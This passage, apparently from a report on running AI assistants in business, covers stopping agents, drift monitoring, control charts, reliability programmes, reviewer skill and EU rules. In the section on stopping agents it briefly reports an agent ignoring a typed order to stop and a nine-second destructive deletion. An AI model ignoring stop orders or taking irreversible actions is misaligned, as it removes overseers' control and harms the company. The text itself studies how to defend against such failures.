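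When an action can't be undone, the company may be able to offset it with a compensating action, such as a refund, a correction or a request to return the money. Compensating actions can fail, for example if the recipient of the €80,000 has already spent it. They also require a record of what the agent changed, so the software should save the previous value before each change. Restoring the renamed chat account, for example, requires knowing its old name. If the agent itself carries out the compensation, it can make another mistake.

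### Stopping an agent

The company needs a control outside the agent that withdraws its access, because an agent may ignore "stop" typed into the chat, as Lemkin's did when he ordered a freeze. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, since a process that has lost contact with its supervisor can still be running. Jarmak therefore recommends that the systems receiving an agent's actions check whether it still has authority and reject the action if not. In the invoice example, the payment system would reject the agent's requests as soon as a clerk presses the button.

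Any clerk who sees a wrong payment should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. The procedure should also name someone to find out which actions the agent completed, since a sudden stop may leave an invoice paid but not recorded. Needless stops cause some delay, but if managers blame clerks for them, clerks will hesitate when a stop is justified.

Software can also stop an agent automatically when it makes no progress or exceeds its budget. Such a rule could have cut short the 81 turns of waiting for Alex Turner. According to the annotations, it would have applied in 40% of the 95 failed runs, though nobody reran the agents to see whether it would have helped. Too strict a rule would also interrupt agents that are properly waiting for a slow reply.

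It should be clear when a task has been stopped before it was finished. In a separate text search of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 25 in which a content filter had stopped the main agent and the surrounding software then issued a "final answer" that no agent had written. If a filter stops the invoice company's agent, the software should mark the task as unfinished and pass it to a clerk.

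The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. A stop button helps with errors that continue for minutes or hours, such as a series of wrong refunds. The company has to rely on permissions, delays and backups set up before the agent starts to protect it from a single fast, destructive action.

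## Monitoring a system in use

Permissions, delays and backups limit the damage a single wrong action can do, but they don't show whether an AI system has begun to make more mistakes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its performance gets worse. Ordinary software monitoring, which checks for crashes and slow responses, would not detect this. The invoice company therefore has to keep measuring how often the assistant's drafts are right.

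### Why a passed test expires

A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested, the mix of inputs it was given and the rules used to judge its output. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold. Engineers call such changes drift.

Inputs drift when a system receives material unlike what it was tested on. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The live data differed enough from the past data that the threshold for flagging a mammogram needed recalibration.

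Inputs can also change at a single site when somebody updates other software. *The impact of updated imaging software* examined models that diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound measurements. Only some performed well on data from the updated software, so a company can't judge the effect of an update without testing its own system.

The correct output can change while the inputs look the same. Germany cut its standard rate of value-added tax from 19% to 16% on 1 July 2020 and restored it six months later. An assistant still using the old rate after the cut would calculate the tax included in a €1,160 total as €185.21 instead of €160, even if it read the total correctly. In medicine, the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* lists new treatment guidelines among the changes that can make a model's predictions fail.

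The system can also change without the deployer's knowledge. In March 2023, developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 reported that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that forum posts revealed the change about 168 hours after it began, and that no monitoring alert went off. GPT-4 had come out only in the middle of that month, so developers had little earlier behaviour to compare, and the exact figure deserves little weight. Deployers cause similar changes themselves when they reword a prompt, connect a new tool or replace a document the assistant consults.

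### Ways to detect drift

| Method | Drift in inputs | Drift in what counts as correct | Changes to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing incoming data with test data | Yes | No | No |
| Rerunning a fixed test | No | Only if someone updates the answers | Yes |
| Auditing a random sample of live output | Yes | Yes, if auditors know the new rules | Yes |

Comparing inputs takes little work because it needs no verified answers. Software can track the language, length and scan quality of each invoice and warn staff when the mix changes. But a large shift in inputs can be harmless, as *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes, so a warning is only a reason to check the output.

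Staff also have to find the cause of a change before they adjust anything. Suppose the share of drafts with low confidence scores doubles. If a faulty scanner has distorted the scores, the company may need a new threshold. If the company has taken on many suppliers with difficult invoices, the scores may still be right, and a lower threshold would let more errors through. The same review cites research in which recalibrating a model for the wrong cause made its probabilities less accurate.

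It also describes a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals, in which a model updated when software detected drift did better during the COVID-19 pandemic than one left unchanged. The reported gain in AUC was 0.44, almost the whole distance from guessing (0.5) to perfect discrimination (1.0). Either the unchanged model had become nearly useless or the figure needs confirmation.

Rerunning fixed tests is the quickest way to notice a change in the model. *PRISM* (2026), a tool for company chatbots, reruns its full test suite every day, so it should detect a change in behaviour within 24 hours. When a test that used to pass now fails, the tool drafts a corrected prompt for a person to review. Some tests will fail by chance. If a suite has 300 cases and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, at least one will fail on about a quarter of days. The company should rerun a failed case several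 times before changing a prompt that works.

### What to measure

Audits of accepted output are the most informative measure because they count the errors that every other check has missed. They matter most where nobody reviews the output, as when a system clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of those X-rays. It considers incident reports insufficient on their own because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

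**Corrections and overrides** take no extra work to count, but the counts are easy to misread. With a confidence threshold of 95%, the invoice company's clerks check 2,000 drafts a month, of which 160 are wrong. They catch 60% of the errors and so correct 96 drafts, or 4.8% of those they check. Suppose the assistant gets worse and 240 of these drafts are wrong, while the clerks, who have grown used to good drafts, catch only 40%. They still correct 96 drafts, so the correction rate stays at 4.8%, but the number of errors they miss rises from 64 to 144.

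A low override rate can mean a good system or an inattentive reviewer, and a high one can mean that reviewers are changing correct drafts. Planting known errors in the drafts helps to tell these explanations apart. If reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors and correct 96 real ones, the drafts they checked probably contained about 240 real errors (96/0.4).

**Complaints** reveal errors that nobody inside the company has noticed, but only some kinds. Suppliers are more likely to complain about being underpaid than about being overpaid. Asking users for feedback has a similar bias. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

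A **near miss** is an error that somebody stops just before it does harm, for example when a clerk phones a supplier and learns that the new bank details are wrong. Near misses are usually more common than losses, so they give the company more to learn from. For each one, the company should record which check stopped the error and which earlier checks missed it.

Like test results, all these figures need to be broken down **by subgroup**. If the error rate for German invoices jumped from 1% to 30%, a weekly audit of 200 drafts would find only about three more errors, an increase that is hard to tell from chance. An additional sample of 40 German invoices would contain about 12 errors in the first week.

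### How long an alarm takes

Even a stable system produces more errors in some weeks than in others. A control chart is a rule for deciding when an error count is too high to attribute to chance.

Suppose auditors check 200 randomly chosen accepted drafts a week, and 1% of accepted drafts are normally wrong. (This is close to the 104 escaped errors per 10,000 drafts in the earlier example with a 95% threshold.) They expect two errors a week, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 1.41. A standard three-sigma chart puts its limit three standard deviations above the expected number:

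2 + 3 × 1.41 = 6.2

The chart therefore raises an alarm at seven errors. If nothing has changed, the chance of seven or more in a given week is 0.43%, so a false alarm comes about once every 233 weeks. If the true error rate doubles to 2%, the weekly chance is only 10.9%, so the alarm takes about nine weeks on average (1/0.109). In that time, roughly 210 more wrong drafts than usual get through.

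The chart is slow because it judges each week separately. Five or more errors in one week happen by chance about once in twenty weeks, but a month of such weeks would be very unlikely. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week. Let *x* be this week's number of errors and *S* the running total:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *x* − 3)

The 3 is halfway between the two errors expected at the normal rate and the four expected at double that rate. In normal weeks, *S* tends to fall back to 0, and after the error rate doubles, it tends to rise by one a week. Suppose the alarm limit is 6 and auditors find four, five, three and six errors in successive weeks. *S* goes from 0 to 1, 3, 3 and 6, so the alarm comes in the fourth week, though no week had seven errors.

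The table gives the average times for several limits, assuming that *S* is 0 when the error rate doubles.

| Chart | Weeks to detect a doubling | Weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, alarm at seven errors | 9.2 | 233 |
| CUSUM, limit 6 | 6.2 | 436 |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 5.2 | 197 |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 4.2 | 88 |

With a limit of 6, the CUSUM is faster than the standard chart and less prone to false alarms. Lowering the limit to 4 shortens detection by two more weeks, but a false alarm then comes about every 20 months instead of every eight years. Many companies would accept that, provided an investigation takes a day or two and doesn't stop all payments. The standard chart can be quicker to detect a sudden large rise, because it signals after seven errors in one week, whereas a CUSUM that starts at 0 with a limit of 6 needs nine. A company can run both, but it will have more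 false alarms.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier work that applied cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts to clinical AI. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem as detecting a change quickly while controlling false alarms. It also warns that successive interactions with a language model may not be independent.

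The figures also depend on knowing the normal error rate. If it is 1.2%, the standard chart raises a false alarm about every 90 weeks instead of every 233. Auditing 200 drafts a week takes 50 hours at 15 minutes per draft, the time needed to find 95% of errors in Lijo's model. A smaller company might audit 50 drafts and accept a longer delay, or concentrate on entries that a clerk can quickly compare with the register, such as account numbers.

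### The programme of Pan, Hong and Xie

A chart is useful only if staff know what to count and how to respond to an alarm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Rong Pan, Yili Hong and Min Xie, September 2026) sets out a programme for both, adapting methods engineers use for machines and conventional software.

The first step is to define what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie's definition covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, so a correct payment that the assistant had no permission to make is a failure. If the assistant can't read a blurred invoice and passes it to a clerk, they would count that as a success.

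The company must also record **exposure**, meaning how much work the system has done. For a car this is miles driven, and for an agent it may be hours of work or calls to other software. The invoice company can use the number of drafts.

**Change control** means recording every change to the model, prompt, tools, rules or workflow and retesting whatever the change could affect. For medical laboratories, *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends that each release have a locked model version and a record of the data and software it depends on. Without such records, a company couldn't tell whether a rise in errors came from a new prompt or from a supplier's new invoice design.

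Improvements need retesting too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* cites a study in which the newer of two versions of a mammography system found a larger share of cancers than human readers did. But a better version may distribute its confidence scores differently, and then the old threshold no longer holds back the right cases. For the invoice company, the events that trigger a retest might be:

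| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or setting | All test cases and the confidence threshold |
| Reworded prompt | All test cases, with repeated runs |
| New tax rate or payment policy | Affected cases, after correcting the answer key |
| Supplier with a new language or layout | A fresh sample of that supplier's invoices |
| Alarm on the control chart | New cases resembling the errors found |

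Failure reports then go through a loop that engineers call FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). Suppose an auditor reports several wrong amounts on German invoices. An analyst finds that the assistant misreads decimal commas, and somebody changes the software that prepares the invoices. The report stays open until new evidence shows that the correction works. If the assistant makes no errors on 50 new German invoices, the 3/*n* rule puts its error rate on them below 6%, compared with 30% before the change. The company also reruns the other test cases, because the change may have broken how the assistant reads decimal points.

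The record of each incident should link the error to the task, the system version, the information and tools the agent used, any human intervention, the severity and the correction. Keeping these records takes work and can raise privacy problems, since the logs may contain customers' data. Pan, Hong and Xie accept that companies may have to protect sensitive content, as long as someone can still reconstruct the event from the record.

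The paper is a proposal and does not test whether companies that follow it have fewer failures. According to the paper, several of the controls it recommends for agents are sound practice, but nobody has yet measured their effect in the field.

### Why counts are not rates

Suppose the invoice company records 20 wrong payments out of 10,000 in one month and 30 out of 20,000 in the next. The error rate has fallen from 0.2% to 0.15%, but managers who saw only the number of wrong payments would conclude that the assistant had got worse.

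Pan, Hong and Xie demonstrate the point with driverless cars tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The events are disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

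Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times Waymo's. Disengagements are not crashes, and a car can behave dangerously without a disengagement, so the table doesn't rank the companies by safety.

The last column also needs careful reading, because Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if events occurred independently at a steadily changing rate. After Pan, Hong and Xie allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's 2% decline from no change, and they recommend continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear.

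Errors at the invoice company may cluster in the same way, for instance when one bad batch of scans spoils many drafts. If clustering doubled the variance of the weekly count, the three-sigma limit would rise from 6.2 to about 8. A chart that still used 6.2 would produce too many false alarms.

Public collections of AI incidents do not record how much the systems were used. Pan, Hong and Xie consider these collections useful for learning how systems fail, but not for estimating how often.

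### Official guidance

Governments recommend monitoring more often than they explain how to do it. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with more than 200 participants and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026, divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs steadily, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has on society.

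The document is mainly a list of unsolved problems. Participants lacked trusted standards, performance baselines and verified answers to compare live output with, and they struggled to detect drift. They also asked how often to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation and who may act on a finding. A company can't use the document to decide how large its weekly audit should be, but it can use the six categories to look for gaps in its own plan. NIST has also proposed recommendations on responding to AI malfunctions, but they focus on national security and public safety, so they may be less useful for ordinary payment errors.

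On 19 October 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance covers the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It explains how existing rules apply to AI instead of adding new ones, and firms should expect closer supervision. In medicine, Harvey (2026) reports in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey expects this to help patients only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it.

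Few studies have tested monitoring tools in live use. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled evaluations, and 9 evaluated monitoring in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic research, including vendors' own claims. The tools may still work, but a company should test its alarms by feeding in known errors before it relies on them.

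### Acting on an alarm

Naveed and colleagues also found that software does much of the monitoring and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating and responding. An alert sent to a shared mailbox may therefore lead to no action. The invoice company should name one person, such as the head of accounts payable, who must respond within a working day, and a deputy to cover absences. That person needs the authority to restrict the assistant without first getting the agreement of the department that bought it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* calls for both an owner and "stop rules", which specify in advance what result will take a system out of use.

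The response to an alarm can be gradual. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as possible steps, depending on the risk. The head of accounts payable might first find out whether the errors share a supplier, an invoice type or a starting date. Meanwhile, clerks can check every draft of the affected kind. If only the 500 German invoices are affected, this takes about 42 hours a month at five minutes each. If nobody can find the cause, or if the errors include wrong account numbers, the company should hold all payments above a certain amount until a clerk has confirmed them.

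Each of these steps needs a fallback that already exists. Returning to the previous model version works only if the vendor still offers it and the company has kept the matching prompt and threshold. Returning to human work requires people who can do it, and a company that has moved most of its clerks to other jobs can't replace them in a week. It could arrange for temporary staff in advance, agree with suppliers on which payments can wait, and every few months process one day's invoices without the assistant to find out how long that takes.

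## Responsibility, workload and the right to contest errors

A company can fall back on human work only if its staff still have the skill and the time to do it. Both belong to social robustness. The idea sounds vague, but a company can split it into five conditions and look for evidence of each:

1. A named person answers for each use of AI.
2. Reviewers have enough time, and the authority to stop an output.
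3. Staff can report errors, including their own, without penalty.
4. Staff keep the skill to find errors unaided.
5. People affected by an error can get it corrected.

### Two firms with the same model

Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, use the same invoice assistant with the same settings. Each firm receives 10,000 invoices a month, and the assistant gets 200 drafts wrong at each. At both firms, the confidence threshold sends 2,000 drafts to clerks, including 160 of the wrong ones. The other 40 wrong drafts go through unchecked.

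Alder's clerks spend five minutes on each draft, or 167 hours a month. Under Lijo's formula, with the same assumptions as before, they find 63% of the errors, or 101. Birch has moved most of its clerks to other work and allows one minute per draft, which is enough to find 18%, or 29. So Alder makes 99 wrong payments a month and Birch makes 171.

Suppose suppliers complain about half of these payments. At Alder, a named accountant has to answer within a week and can correct the payment, so about 50 errors remain. At Birch, complaints go to a shared mailbox that nobody has to read, and all 171 errors remain. Birch has more than three times as many uncorrected errors as Alder, although the model is equally accurate at both firms.

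These figures are invented, but a real company can test each condition:

| Condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Named person | Pick ten recent outputs and ask who answers for each |
| Time and authority | Plant an error and see whether the clerk stops the payment |
| Reporting | Compare the errors that auditors find with those that staff reported |
| Skill | Have clerks check drafts with the automatic checks switched off |
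| Correction | Submit a complaint about a known error and time the response |

The first condition is easy to meet on paper. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that oversight has to be deliberately assigned, with training, time, clear duties and the power to intervene. They warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control. If Birch named a clerk as its "AI owner" but gave that clerk no extra time and no way to stop a payment, the appointment would mainly determine who gets blamed for errors. The owner also has to be a human, since a tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to hold its chatbot responsible for its own actions.

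### What employees report

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed 32,352 workers in 47 countries. It found that 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, with 24% doing so only rarely and 42% at least sometimes. Skipping a check can be reasonable if an error would do little harm.

The finding that 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes at work is closer to evidence of harm, though the question did not cover how serious the mistakes were. All these answers are self-reported, and people may understate habits that make them look careless.

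Employees under more strain reported more complacent use of AI, but the correlation was modest (0.31) and can't show which causes the other. AI had reduced the workload for 40% of employees and increased it for 26%. In advanced economies, only 55% of employees at organisations using AI said that somebody was accountable for overseeing it. Lockey and Gillespie report that 61% of employees had at some point avoided revealing their use of AI, so even a named person may not know where staff use it.

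Training had mixed results. Employees with AI training were more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% compared with 40% of those without). But they were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), and this was still true after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. A company therefore can't assume a course will make up for a lack of time.

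Unchecked output can also create work for colleagues. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but is of little use to the person who receives it. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports on a September 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers, carried out with Stanford's Social Media Lab. Of those surveyed, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp, which sells services meant to improve how staff use AI, estimates the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

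These two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop. Across all 10,000 employees, it would come to $22 million. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out a more basic problem. The survey asked about bad work that people believed was AI-generated, but not how much bad work they would have received without AI or how much time good AI output had saved them. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* quotes a much smaller difference, with each case taking only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. If bad documents are no more common than before, the extra cost is about a sixth of the published cost, or $1.5 million.

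### Tools that do not suit the work

Some errors begin before review, when developers build a tool that doesn't fit the job. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to measure how often this happens. They took 1,256 incidents from a public database and used a language model to pick out those that happened at work. For 214 of these, they had asked workers familiar with the task whether they would want, for example, a practical or an imaginative AI system, or a fast or an explainable one.

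The language model then judged from news reports whether the system had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this measure, unwanted traits contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. The researchers also surveyed 197 developers. They attributed a mismatch to developers if the developers' preferences differed from the workers', which was the case for 74% of the mismatched tasks. (The paper's own counts, 293 out of 378, give 78%.)

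Developers differed from workers most often by preferring basic output over precise output and fast output over explainable output, so the researchers blame a focus on efficiency. But the 74% covers every kind of difference, and the developers had answered a general survey and had not necessarily built any of the systems involved. The most common mismatch, "basic" output where workers wanted "precise", is also hard to distinguish from output that is wrong. The study is still a good reason to ask clerks what they need before buying a tool for them, but it doesn't establish that developers caused three quarters of the problems.

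In one of the incidents, a system that decided where to send field engineers raised false alarms, but the engineers had no authority to override it and the automation team had none to turn it off.

### The system-safety view

Safety engineers studied such problems long before companies used language models. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its users, managers and regulators. A system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, for example when an AI assistant reads an invoice correctly but nobody checks that the goods arrived.

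*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The analysis starts from a hazard, a system state that can lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. At Alder, one hazard is a payment ready to go to an account nobody has confirmed. The company turns this into a constraint that the payment software must not release such a payment, then assigns a person or program to enforce it.

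Whoever enforces it needs a clear goal, the ability to act, information about what is happening, and an accurate idea of how the process works. A clerk at Birch may know the goal but be unable to act, because only a manager can stop a payment. The clerk may also see the draft but not the invoice, and may think the software compared the account with the supplier register when it only checked the format of the account number. Reminding the clerk to be more careful would not solve any of these problems.

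Leveson treats an operator's error as a product of the working environment. Dobbe's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and driver supervision, and for doing too little about its drivers' complacency. Replacing the driver would have left these weaknesses in place.

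Systems also tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. Birch may have started with five minutes per draft, then cut the time to three and finally to one because nothing had gone badly wrong. Each cut would have seemed safe given the one before.

Leveson also calls blame the enemy of safety, because staff who fear punishment hide what they know. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker recommends a "just culture", in which a company decides before anything goes wrong who will judge a mistake and how. The company keeps this process separate from performance reviews and lets staff appeal. People still have to explain what they did, but a clerk who reports having approved a wrong payment should be better off than one who conceals it.

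### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s and 1990s, other researchers looked for organisations that did dangerous work with very few errors and asked what they had in common. Thomas Dietterich's *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019) summarises five practices that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld identified in 1999. The right-hand column applies each practice to the invoice firms.

| Practice | At an invoice firm |
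|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff study near misses and look harder if a month passes without any |
| Reluctance to simplify | A clerk, a buyer and an engineer each suggest causes for a rise in errors |
| Sensitivity to operations | Somebody follows the whole day's drafts, not just the flagged ones |
| Commitment to resilience | Staff practise working without the assistant |
| Flexible structure | Any clerk can stop payments, and reports go to whoever has the expertise |

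Dietterich argues that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation can't become highly reliable. In 15 trials of face recognition by the South Wales police, the software identified 234 wanted people but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. A team that calmly checks every alarm might still use the software safely, but an officer who receives the same alarms through a body camera while facing someone who may be armed can't check them properly.

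There is little direct evidence that these ideas reduce errors when organisations apply them to AI. Dietterich argues by analogy and Dobbe from individual cases, and Dobbe warns that it would be naive to expect the ideas to transfer easily. Researchers chose the original organisations for their good records, so it is hard to know whether less successful organisations followed the same practices. A strong safety culture can also fail. Aviation is famous for its safety culture, yet Boeing bypassed checks on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. In 2024 the US public health agency CDC noted that there was very little detailed guidance on evaluating the risks of AI systems at work.

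Some practices cost so little that a company can try them without strong evidence. For three months, Alder could let any clerk stop payments, then count how many stops were justified and how much delay the others caused.

### Keeping the skill to find errors

Clerks who rely on automatic checks get less practice at finding errors themselves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several clinics. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. In the Melbourne survey, 49% of employees said they at least sometimes used AI for a task instead of learning to do it.

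Gan and Gan argue that even a well-run company may let these skills decline. If its automatic checker is weak, extra training for clerks prevents many errors and pays for itself. If the checker catches nearly everything, the same training prevents few errors as long as the checker works. Cutting the training can then minimise expected costs, even if the company counts all the harm that errors cause. They simulated three organisations that do this:

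| Automatic checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found with checker | Errors found when checker first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with invented inputs. They don't justify using weak checkers, because the organisation with the strong checker missed fewer errors on average (8.8%, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker), counting both periods when the checker worked and periods when it failed. But the organisation with the strong checker was poorly prepared when the checker failed, which was when it depended most on its staff.

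A company can measure this ability by giving clerks new drafts with verified answers and switching off the automatic checks. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of how well people tell wrong items from correct ones:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors found) − *z*(share of correct items wrongly flagged)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(95%) is 1.645 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. False alarms lower the score, so a clerk can't do well by rejecting everything.

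Suppose Alder's clerks check 100 wrong and 100 correct drafts unaided. They find 50 of the errors and wrongly flag five correct drafts, which gives a *d*′ of 1.645. With the automatic checks switched on, they find 91 errors with the same number of false alarms, and *d*′ rises to about 3.0. For independent sources of evidence, the squares of *d*′ add up. The clerks' own ability accounts for about 2.7 of the total of 8.9, so the checks add about 6.2. If the checks' squared *d*′ is higher than 6.2 when they are tested alone, either they overlap with what the clerks already notice or the clerks aren't making full use of them.

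The clerks would need a *d*′ of 2.93 (1.645 + 1.282) to find 90% of errors unaided with the same share of false alarms. The square of that is 8.6, about three times the square of their present *d*′, 2.7. Accepting more false alarms is a quicker remedy. If the clerks flagged 20% of correct drafts instead of 5%, they would find 79% of errors without further training.

Promising to retrain staff after a failure is not enough. Suppose ability, measured by the square of *d*′, fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to work. To still meet the requirement in the fourth month, the clerks have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required level. In this example, they would need to find about 96% of errors at the start to avoid falling below 90% before the training helps.

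A test with 200 drafts can reveal a large shortfall but not one month's decline, because the standard error of *d*′ is about 0.25.

Nuclear regulation offers a model for regular practice. American reactor operators have to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could similarly require a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests, and supervision for reviewers who fall behind. Checking 50 drafts a month unaided would take each clerk at Alder about four hours.

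### Errors in decisions about workers

A supplier can usually see that a payment is wrong. Workers can also see some errors about themselves, such as missing hours on a payslip or overlapping shifts. But when software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant sees only the rejection and cannot tell from it that there was an error.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI recruitment software typically works. The software extracts information from each CV, scores the applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. If the software misreads a CV's unusual layout and misses five years of experience, the recruiter may never see that applicant.

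Recruiters can look for such errors by reading a random sample of rejected applications. Suppose 400 people apply, the software rejects 380, and 19 of those rejections are mistakes. A recruiter who reads 20 of the 380 at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one mistake, and finding one would be a reason to read more.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe how Amazon used software to manage and dismiss its Flex drivers, who deliver parcels. The system based dismissals mainly on punctuality, with little human involvement, and penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic, weather or difficult routes.

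A court case in Houston, Texas, shows how hard it can be to contest a score. The city's school district judged teachers by their pupils' progress in tests, using EVAAS, a statistical system (not a language model) from the company SAS. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but SAS kept its method secret from them and the district. The district did not check the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores with the information they had.

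The district also admitted that scores could be wrong, but it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score. It said it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change all the other teachers' scores.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. Their expert could not verify the scores without access to the secret method. On 4 May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith dismissed some of their claims but let them go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify and paying $237,000 towards legal costs.

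The teachers needed more than three years and a union's support to obtain this. Nobody established how many scores were wrong, because nobody outside SAS could recalculate them. An employer can avoid this problem by buying only scoring systems that let it recalculate an individual's result. The employer should also show workers the data about them, and postpone a dismissal until someone with the power to reverse it has examined evidence other than the score.

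The consequences can be worse when an institution makes the same kind of error about many people. Dobbe describes how the Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, with help from software that rated their risk. Many fell deeply into debt, and some had to sell their homes.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including those employers use to select or manage workers. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also gives people subject to certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. An ordinary invoice assistant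 is not on the high-risk list, so Alder and Birch would not have these duties.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes how an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The table also includes two directives, which take effect through national law.

| Rules | Main protection | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed uses such as recruitment | Human oversight and deployer duties | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
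| AI Act, AI in certain regulated products | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | Human decisions and a right to review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |

The Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through an app, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. A worker can ask for a review and must receive a reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

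The new product liability rules make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective software. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume that the software was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. Under these rules, a worker injured by a defective warehouse robot could claim, but Alder could not recover €80,000 sent to the wrong account, and an applicant could not claim for a lost job offer. The EU has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped claimants prove their case.

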